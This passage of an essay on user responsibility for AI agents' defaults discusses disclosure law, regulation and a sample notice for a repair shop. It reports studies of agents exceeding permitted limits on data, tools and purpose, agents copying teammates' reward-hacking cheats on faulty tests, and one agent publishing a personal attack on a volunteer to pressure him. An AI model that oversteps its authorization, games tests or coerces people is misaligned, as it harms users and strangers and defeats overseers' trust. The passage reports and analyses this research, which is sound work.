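*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on tasks that each had a permitted way to finish and a tempting way that broke a limit on data, tools, purpose or time. The most capable models broke these limits at rates of 43% to 61%, although 86% of the tasks analysed were completed within the limits in at least one run. More capable models broke them more often, so users can't simply wait for better ones. The tasks were built to tempt the models, and everyday rates may be far lower. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases of agents overstepping outside laboratories, but a collection of cases can't show how common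 this is.

### Agents that copy one another

The findings that most challenge informed acceptance concern agents that behave well until their surroundings change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty, so that correct code failed it. The agents were told not to write code merely to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

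Only 7% of agents using one of OpenAI's models cheated when working alone. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a rejected or accepted cheat in the record still cheated. The behaviour also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

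A small change in wording caused some of the cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The model and the published rule were the same in both cases. An ordinary user would not guess that such a sentence mattered.

After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is the best reply for those who hold the user responsible, because a user who could choose a steadier agent but picks a worse one to save money seems responsible for the difference. But users would have to know which agent is steadier, and the ranking may change. Vaid cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

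All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. It isn't known whether agents that order parts or collect debts would also copy one another's cheating. If they do, an owner who has watched an agent behave well for a year will still know little about how it will act after seeing a supplier's agent break a rule and get away with it.

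Anthropic (2026) recounts how a volunteer who helps maintain a software library rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to force a change of mind. It's hard to imagine a list of defaults that would have prepared the agent's owner for that. The owner might have known, in general terms, that agents sometimes do unexpected things. That may be enough to make someone responsible for watching the agent closely, but it doesn't show that they accepted an attack on a stranger.

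### Whom people blame

In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described to participants crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

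This matches what happened to Vasquez and, roughly, the Florida jury's decision that McGee was 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would therefore let makers off too lightly. The Florida verdict doesn't support that fear, since the jury also ordered Tesla to pay heavy punitive damages. Jurors had heard weeks of evidence about the company's choices, whereas participants in an experiment read a short story that hardly mentions the maker. The experiments on human attribution of causality found that people hold the user less responsible once the story includes a developer.

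The experiments don't settle whom people ought to blame. People may blame the human because a person can feel guilt and a machine can't, but that is no reason to blame the human more, only a reason not to blame the machine. Or they may think the person should have been paying attention, which is a better reason if the person could have done so. The experiments are more useful for predicting whom people will blame. If people tend to blame the user whenever the developer is out of sight, users will often get more blame than they deserve, and a company can gain by staying out of sight.

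### What delegating does to the user

Delegating can also change how the user behaves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, paid people according to the number they reported after rolling a die, so they could earn more by lying. When people reported the number themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and when they could tell it only how much to favour profit over accuracy, fewer than one in five set it to be honest. The effect was much smaller when they had to write explicit rules for the machine, and it didn't depend on whether they had chosen to delegate or had to.

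A vague goal apparently lets people benefit from a lie without telling one. This counts strongly against a user who says they only switched the agent on. An owner who would be ashamed to write to a customer's employer may be happy to leave on a default that does it, especially if the invoices get paid. Such an owner knows enough about the default to profit from it, and so knows enough to be responsible for it. But in a commercial product, the developer would also have decided to offer a profit setting instead of asking users to say what they wanted done.

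Köbis and colleagues then compared human assistants with language models that received written instructions. People didn't always ask the machines to cheat more than they asked the humans, but the machines were far more likely to obey completely dishonest instructions. A clerk told to get the money in by any means may refuse to write to a customer's boss, and the owner will at least have to think about why. Explicit prohibitions for the particular task made the models refuse more often but usually didn't stop all the cheating, and an owner who is content with the results has no reason to add such a prohibition.

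## What disclosure would make acceptance meaningful

Most users have not accepted their agent's defaults in any strong sense, partly because nobody has described them in a form users could use. A developer could do so, but how much would it have to tell the owner of the repair shop, and when, for switching on the agent to count as informed acceptance? Doctors, the people who run American retirement plans and the makers of dangerous machines have faced versions of this question for decades, and a developer could borrow from their rules.

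### What doctors must tell patients

In 1959 the surgeon William Spence operated on the back of 19-year-old Jerry Canterbury without mentioning that the operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day and soon afterwards could not move his legs. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it mattered to the decision, whatever the profession's custom. A patient who sues must also show that a prudent person who knew of the risk would have refused the treatment.

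The UK Supreme Court went a little further in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and her doctor did not tell her that diabetic mothers face a 9–10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during birth. The doctor thought serious harm to the baby was unlikely, and believed that if she mentioned the risk to every diabetic patient, they would all ask for a caesarean. Montgomery's son was born with severe disabilities. The court held that a doctor must also disclose a risk that this particular patient would care about, if the doctor knows or ought to know that she would. It added that a doctor doesn't meet this duty by overwhelming the patient with technical detail or getting her signature.

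The doctor's reason for keeping quiet is relevant to developers. If telling owners about a default would lead many of them to change it, that is very good evidence that they need to know about it.

The rule about the particular patient looks harder to follow, since a developer with 10,000 customers can't talk to each of them, but its software can read the shop's files. Before sending any reminders, the agent could count how many of the shop's customers had given a work address and tell the owner. Most owners might not care that the agent writes to every address on file, but one whose customers mainly work at a single local factory would.

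Developers do not owe users the duties a doctor owes patients, and about half the American states still judge even a doctor's disclosure by what doctors normally disclose. The medical consent cases are useful here because they describe what a person has to know before a "yes" means much.

### Retirement savers and their defaults

Many American employers let workers choose how to invest their retirement savings. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that developers model their disclosures on the information these workers receive. For funds without a fixed return, the plan must show results over 1, 5 and 10 years beside those of a broad market index, in a chart that makes the options easy to compare. The index lets a saver see that a fund returning 5% a year did poorly if the market returned 9%. For an agent that books travel, Clatterbuck and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of flights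 missed, the average time spent in airports and how much users paid compared with the listed price. They note that such records suit ready-made tools better than proxies fitted to one person, because a proxy's results for other people are a poor guide to how it will act for its own user.

Under American retirement law, the people who run a plan are generally not liable for losses from a worker's own investment choices, provided the worker had enough information and a real range of options. Since 2006, a similar protection has applied when workers make no choice. A plan can put their money into a default fund without being liable for its losses if it notifies them at least 30 days beforehand and again every year, lets them move the money at least once a quarter, and uses an approved type of fund, such as one that invests more conservatively as retirement approaches.

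This is probably the closest thing in settled law to the idea that keeping a disclosed default moves responsibility. It moves the loss, but the protection is narrow. Those who run the plan must still choose the default fund prudently and keep checking it. In *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a lower court's reasoning that workers had no complaint about bad funds on the menu because they could have picked better ones. The savers were also risking only their own money. A developer would have a decent argument for the same protection for the 15% rule on substitute parts, but the comparison fails for the rule about writing to every address, because someone else bears the loss.

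### The warning on the machine

In 1993 Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old who had just started work at a New York grocery store, caught his hand in a meat grinder. The store had removed the safety guard. Hobart, the manufacturer, had put no warning on the machine about using it without the guard, and argued that everybody knows meat grinders are dangerous. The federal appeals court in New York upheld Hobart's liability in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1999). It reasoned that a warning can tell people about a safer way to do the job as well as about the danger. Liriano may well have known that a grinder can take off a hand but not that grinders come with guards.

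A notice from the developer of the repair shop's agent should therefore include the alternative to the default. The warning "Substitute parts may not fit" is true but nearly useless on its own. The owner can act on it if the notice adds that they can make the agent ask first.

Where and when a disclosure appears also matters. A sticker on the grinder would have reached Liriano as he was about to use it, whereas the clearest warnings about George McGee's Tesla were in a manual he never opened. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a consent check comes too late once the payment or message has gone out. They would reserve checks for steps that are hard to reverse, that the agent is unsure about or that affect people other than the user, because people who face constant requests stop thinking about them.

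### Six conditions

These practices suggest that an owner has accepted a default, in a sense that could affect who answers for it, when:

- the developer has stated the default so specifically that the owner could predict a particular act from it;
- the agent does what the statement describes in ordinary use;
- the developer has given the risks as frequencies, with something to compare them to;
- the owner hears about the default before switching the agent on, and again when it is about to matter;
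- the owner can change the default, or do without the agent at a tolerable cost;
- the developer announces changes before they take effect.

Users can easily misread a frequency, so a disclosure has to state what the frequency counts. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes a psychiatrist who warned patients taking Prozac that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Some of them thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. They understood when the psychiatrist said instead that three to five patients in every ten would have a problem. Leaflets for medicines sold in the EU also make clear that they are counting people, explaining that a "common" side effect "may affect up to 1 in 10 people".

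Some of these conditions matter more than others. If the statement is false, the owner has accepted something other than what happened, and meeting the other conditions can't fix that. An owner who gets a true statement without numbers has still accepted a risk, though a vaguer one. Late notice matters little for a default that the owner can reverse the next morning, but a great deal for a letter that has already been sent.

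### What developers publish today

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagined an agent that is told to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. They pointed out that the developer, the company running the agent, the user and even the airline could each have prevented this, so each could blame the others. They wanted at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. They thought agents should start with common-sense assumptions, such as that users would rather not spend money, and should lean towards the least disruptive way of doing a task. They left open how to give users enough context to approve an action sensibly.

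The first Model Spec followed in 2024. By March 2026 its guidance for models was to prefer reversible steps, keep actions in proportion to the task and reduce bad surprises. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, so OpenAI has reorganised the Spec around five values.

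OpenAI does best on announcing changes, since it publishes dated versions with a list of what is different, but it still takes some expertise to see what a change means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and noticed that users can now override the section on controlling side effects, which they couldn't before. According to an AI model he consulted, this changed little in practice, because users could already authorise side effects. Users who leave the setting alone lose nothing, but strangers may be slightly less protected, since one more safeguard now depends on the user not switching it off.

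The Spec is much weaker on specific defaults. An owner could read all of it without learning whether a letter to a customer's employer counts as a bad surprise. OpenAI says the document describes the model, not the whole product, so if another company built the shop's agent on an OpenAI model, the rules about substitutes and reminders would be that company's own. OpenAI also calls the Spec partly a target, so it may not match how a model behaves in use, and the compliance scores Guo and Wolfe published in March were for earlier models and an earlier version of the text.

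The new Spec does contain something like a warning at the moment of use. According to Mowshowitz, the model should check with users when it expects that they might not stand by a request on reflection, as with an angry email. An agent that followed this rule well might ask the owner about the employer's address before sending anything, which could help the owner more than any document. The 2025 version had a related aim, since OpenAI (2025) thought that giving users what they need to make informed decisions would reduce the harm from a model's mistakes.

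Claude's constitution, which Anthropic rewrote in January 2026, is less like a notice to buyers. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude itself and chose precision over ease of reading. It covers the company's general models but not all of its specialised ones. Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the document, including in its system cards, the reports it publishes on its models.

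System cards come closest to giving frequencies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, heeds warnings, deceives users about its coding work and behaves well in realistic office settings. It also reports a forecast of misbehaviour, made by simulating the model's use on OpenAI's internal coding work, which is a good way to study what happens in ordinary use. Two outside organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested the model's alignment. But cards go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, less than eleven weeks later, with a change log.

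An owner would still struggle to use the numbers. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. An older model without its usual safeguards did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. That is a large improvement, reported as a real frequency with a benchmark for comparison. But the test measures behavior on tasks that OpenAI designed to be tempting, and the owner wants to know about orders for brake pads. How much a score of zero shows also depends on the number of attempts. If a model passes 100 out of 100, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

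Most agents come with far less disclosure. By the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues had found system cards specific to the agent for only four of the 30 in their index. They found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25, and no information about outside testing for 23. Companies reported how capable the agent was for nine. Agents for businesses, the kind a repair shop might buy, were the worst documented, with 69 of 104 safety entries empty. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight of its safety entries. Some companies may have tested their agents without publishing the results, so the gaps don't show that no tests were done. But the researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 replied with substantive comments.

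Standards for AI model specs are only starting to appear. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) offer developers guidance on writing them and note that little independent guidance exists.

### What regulators require

Regulators have mostly concentrated on the simpler question of whether people know they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are interacting with an AI, unless it is obvious. That might help a customer who exchanges messages with the shop's agent. It is less clear whether a one-way reminder counts as interaction, and the rule does not require providers to tell the owner what the agent will do by default.

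The Act goes much further for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Once those rules apply, instructions to the businesses using such systems must state the expected accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. These requirements are close to the conditions above. An agent that orders parts and chases invoices would not normally count as high-risk.

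In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority issued guidance for businesses that use AI agents to deal with consumers. It advises them to be open about using an agent and treats them as responsible for the agent's actions, as they would be for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. Under this guidance, the repair shop should tell its customers that it uses an agent, and it remains responsible for what the agent does regardless of what the developer disclosed to the shop.

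The Singapore government's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, comes closest to addressing the user's side. Its section on enabling users to take responsibility recommends telling people what an agent may do, what data it can reach and what they are responsible for, and training employees who integrate agents into their work. The framework is voluntary. It treats user responsibility as something an organisation has to make possible, which is a better approach than relying on a clause in the terms.

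The United States has no general federal rule about describing an agent's defaults to its user, but its broad ban on deceptive business practices applies to claims about AI. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text, to stop advertising 98% accuracy without evidence. Independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. A developer that publishes a frequency therefore has to be able to support it, but one that publishes nothing may face less scrutiny. Some states also have rules about bots. California, for example, bans using one to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something.

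### A notice for the repair shop

A notice that met the conditions could fit on one page. Every figure in this specimen is invented.

| Unless you change it, the agent | What happened in other shops last year | For comparison | You can instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a substitute costing up to 15% more when a part is out of stock | Of 1,000 orders, 60 were substitutions, and shops returned 9 of those parts | Of 60 substitutes that staff chose themselves, shops returned 6 | Make it ask first, lower the limit or ban substitutes |
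| Writes to every address on file when an invoice is 14 days overdue | Of 1,000 reminders, 40 reached someone other than the customer | With billing addresses only, 5 did | Use billing addresses, make it ask first or turn reminders off |
| Never shares customer data outside the shop | It broke this rule 5 times in 50,000 months of use across all shops | No figure for staff | Disconnect the customer records |

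The developer would show this before the owner first switched the agent on. When a part ran out, a short message would give the price of the substitute and repeat the figure for returns. If the developer later wanted to raise the limit to 20%, it would announce the change a month ahead and keep existing customers at 15% until they chose otherwise.

In the row about substitutes, the return rate depends heavily on the denominator. Shops returned 9 parts out of 1,000 orders, or 0.9%, and a developer would prefer to advertise that figure. But an owner deciding about substitutes needs to know that shops returned 9 of the 60 substitutes, or 15%. Returns also leave out parts that didn't fit but that the shop kept because the seller wouldn't take them back. With a sample of only 60, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 8% to 26%. A developer with thousands of customers could estimate it much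 more precisely.

An average can also mislead a particular owner. Suppose 10 of the 60 substitutes were for cars more than 20 years old, and 6 of the 9 returns came from that group. Shops sent back 60% of the substitutes for old cars and only 6% of the rest. If, as before, a part that fits earns the shop $300 and one that doesn't costs it $460, the default earns an average of $186 per substitute (85% of $300 minus 15% of $460). For an owner who restores old cars, it loses an average of $156 (40% of $300 minus 60% of $460). The developer can see from the orders which kind of shop it is serving. Under the reasoning in *Montgomery*, giving the restorer only the overall average would not be enough.

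### What the owner would have accepted

An owner who read this notice and left everything on would have accepted much more than one who read only the three rules. In case A, where the part didn't fit, this owner would have known that shops return about one substitute in seven, and could have made the agent ask. Unless the shop specialised in old cars, the owner could fairly bear the whole loss.

The notice weakens the owner's position in case B, where the agent wrote to a customer's employer. A shop that sends 500 reminders a year would expect about 20 to reach the wrong person. An owner who saw that and kept the setting can hardly tell the customer that the letter was unexpected.

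The developer's position also gets worse, because it had counted the misdirected letters and knew that using billing addresses would prevent most of them. The customer's lawyer would want to use the number in the notice as evidence. This gives developers a reason not to count errors, which is probably the best argument for requiring them to count. Courts could also help by treating a developer that never measured an obvious risk at least as harshly as one that measured it and carried on.

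For the leak in case C, 5 breaches in 50,000 months is one in 10,000 per shop per month, or about one shop in 830 each year. The owner could use that figure to decide whether to buy insurance or to keep the customer records away from the agent.

### The case against disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that requiring companies to disclose information is one of the most common and least successful forms of regulation. They count informed consent in medicine among the failures, so they would doubt a test that starts with *Canterbury*. Many patients sign a consent form and soon can't recall the risks it described.

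Their explanation is that disclosure depends on people wanting to make every important decision themselves and gathering and weighing the facts, which they mostly don't do. People have limited time and would rather have advice from someone they trust. Simplifying each notice doesn't solve this, because there are too many notices. A shop owner with ten software products, each with ten defaults, has a hundred notices to read before any updates. Lawmakers keep requiring disclosure because it costs the government little and offends almost nobody, but it can displace rules that would work and give companies an undeserved defence.

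Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared two parts of the United States' 2009 credit card reform. One required statements to show how much a customer would save by paying off the balance within three years, and it raised the share of accounts paying at that rate by 0.4 percentage points. The other limited fees, and the researchers estimated that it saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year.

Disclosure may even make the discloser behave worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those who had to reveal this exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. A developer that has warned users about a risky default might similarly feel that it has met its obligation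 to them.

If hardly anyone reads or weighs a disclosure, a rule that shifts responsibility for an agent to whoever received the disclosure will mostly shift it to people who never meaningfully accepted the agent's defaults. This does not rule out other grounds for holding users responsible, such as that a shop profits from its agent or could choose not to use one.

### Fewer notices, safer defaults and outside testers

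One reply is that the critics mostly object to long documents that ask for a signature, not to a message about one part at the moment of purchase. But even short notices become a problem when there are many of them, so the developer has to choose what the agent asks about. Suppose the shop places 1,000 orders and sends 500 reminders a year. An agent that asked about everything would interrupt the owner 1,500 times, and the evidence on approvals suggests the owner would soon stop reading. An agent that asked only about the 60 substitutes and the 20 or so reminders that seem to be going to the wrong person would ask about 80 times a year, or three times a fortnight. That seems manageable, as long as the agent is good at spotting doubtful addresses.

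A default that needs little explaining would be better still. If the agent wrote only to billing addresses, an owner who read nothing would be fairly safe, and so would the customers. The few owners who wanted to use every address would have to switch that on, and they are the owners who should see the 40 in 1,000 figure. Their acceptance would also be much easier to believe, because they would have acted to express it. American product law likewise favors a safer design over a warning. This is a partial concession to the critics, because a developer with safe defaults depends less on anyone's acceptance, so there is less responsibility for acceptance to move.

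Independent testing suits people who want advice more than data. In 2020 Euro NCAP, which tests cars for European buyers, graded ten driver-assistance systems. Tesla's Model 3 did very well on technical performance but was graded only "moderate" overall, because it did too little to keep the driver engaged and the testers thought the name Autopilot was misleading. A buyer could understand that grade without knowing anything about sensors. A similar grade for agents might cover how often they overstep and how clearly they explain their limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues also want developers to commit to outside audits, but Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents in their index.

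The evidence that grades work is disputed. One study found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades in 1998. A 2019 reanalysis attributed much of that drop to a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions across southern California before the grades were introduced. Agents also change faster than kitchens, so a tester would have to repeat the tests after each major update.

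### What no notice can do

Even a perfect notice to the shop's owner doesn't inform the customer. The shop could partly fix this by asking each customer, when they drop off the car, which address it may use for bills. A customer who gives a work address has agreed to letters there, and asking takes almost no effort. This works because the customer is the one who accepts, so it doesn't extend to anyone else the agent might affect, such as a previous owner of the car whose details are still on file.

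People the shop can't ask in advance can at least learn what happened. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected outsider may need to know only which action involved them, on whose authority the agent acted, which organisation is responsible and how to get a mistake corrected. A reminder letter could include all of that in two lines at the bottom. The employer who opened it could tell the shop the address was wrong. This offers a way to seek a remedy, but it isn't consent, because the letter has already arrived.

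A notice also can't cover conduct that departs from it. Even if the specimen discloses departures by giving the number of leaks, the owner in case C has accepted only the leaks that remain after the developer has taken reasonable precautions. Similarly, a patient who accepts a 1% risk of infection accepts an infection that happens despite proper care, but can still sue if the surgeon didn't wash. If the agent published the list because the developer never built a simple block on sending records out, the developer can't use the figure in the notice as a defence.

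A broad disclosure, such as a warning that an agent may do anything at all, fails the condition about stating defaults specifically, because the owner can't predict any particular act from it. It is close to the clauses about "all actions" that users already click past. The more precise a developer's notice is, the more the owner can be said to have accepted, and the easier it is to tell when the agent has gone beyond it. If an update raised the rate of leaks from one in 10,000 a month to one in 1,000 and the developer said nothing, the owner would have accepted only the old rate.
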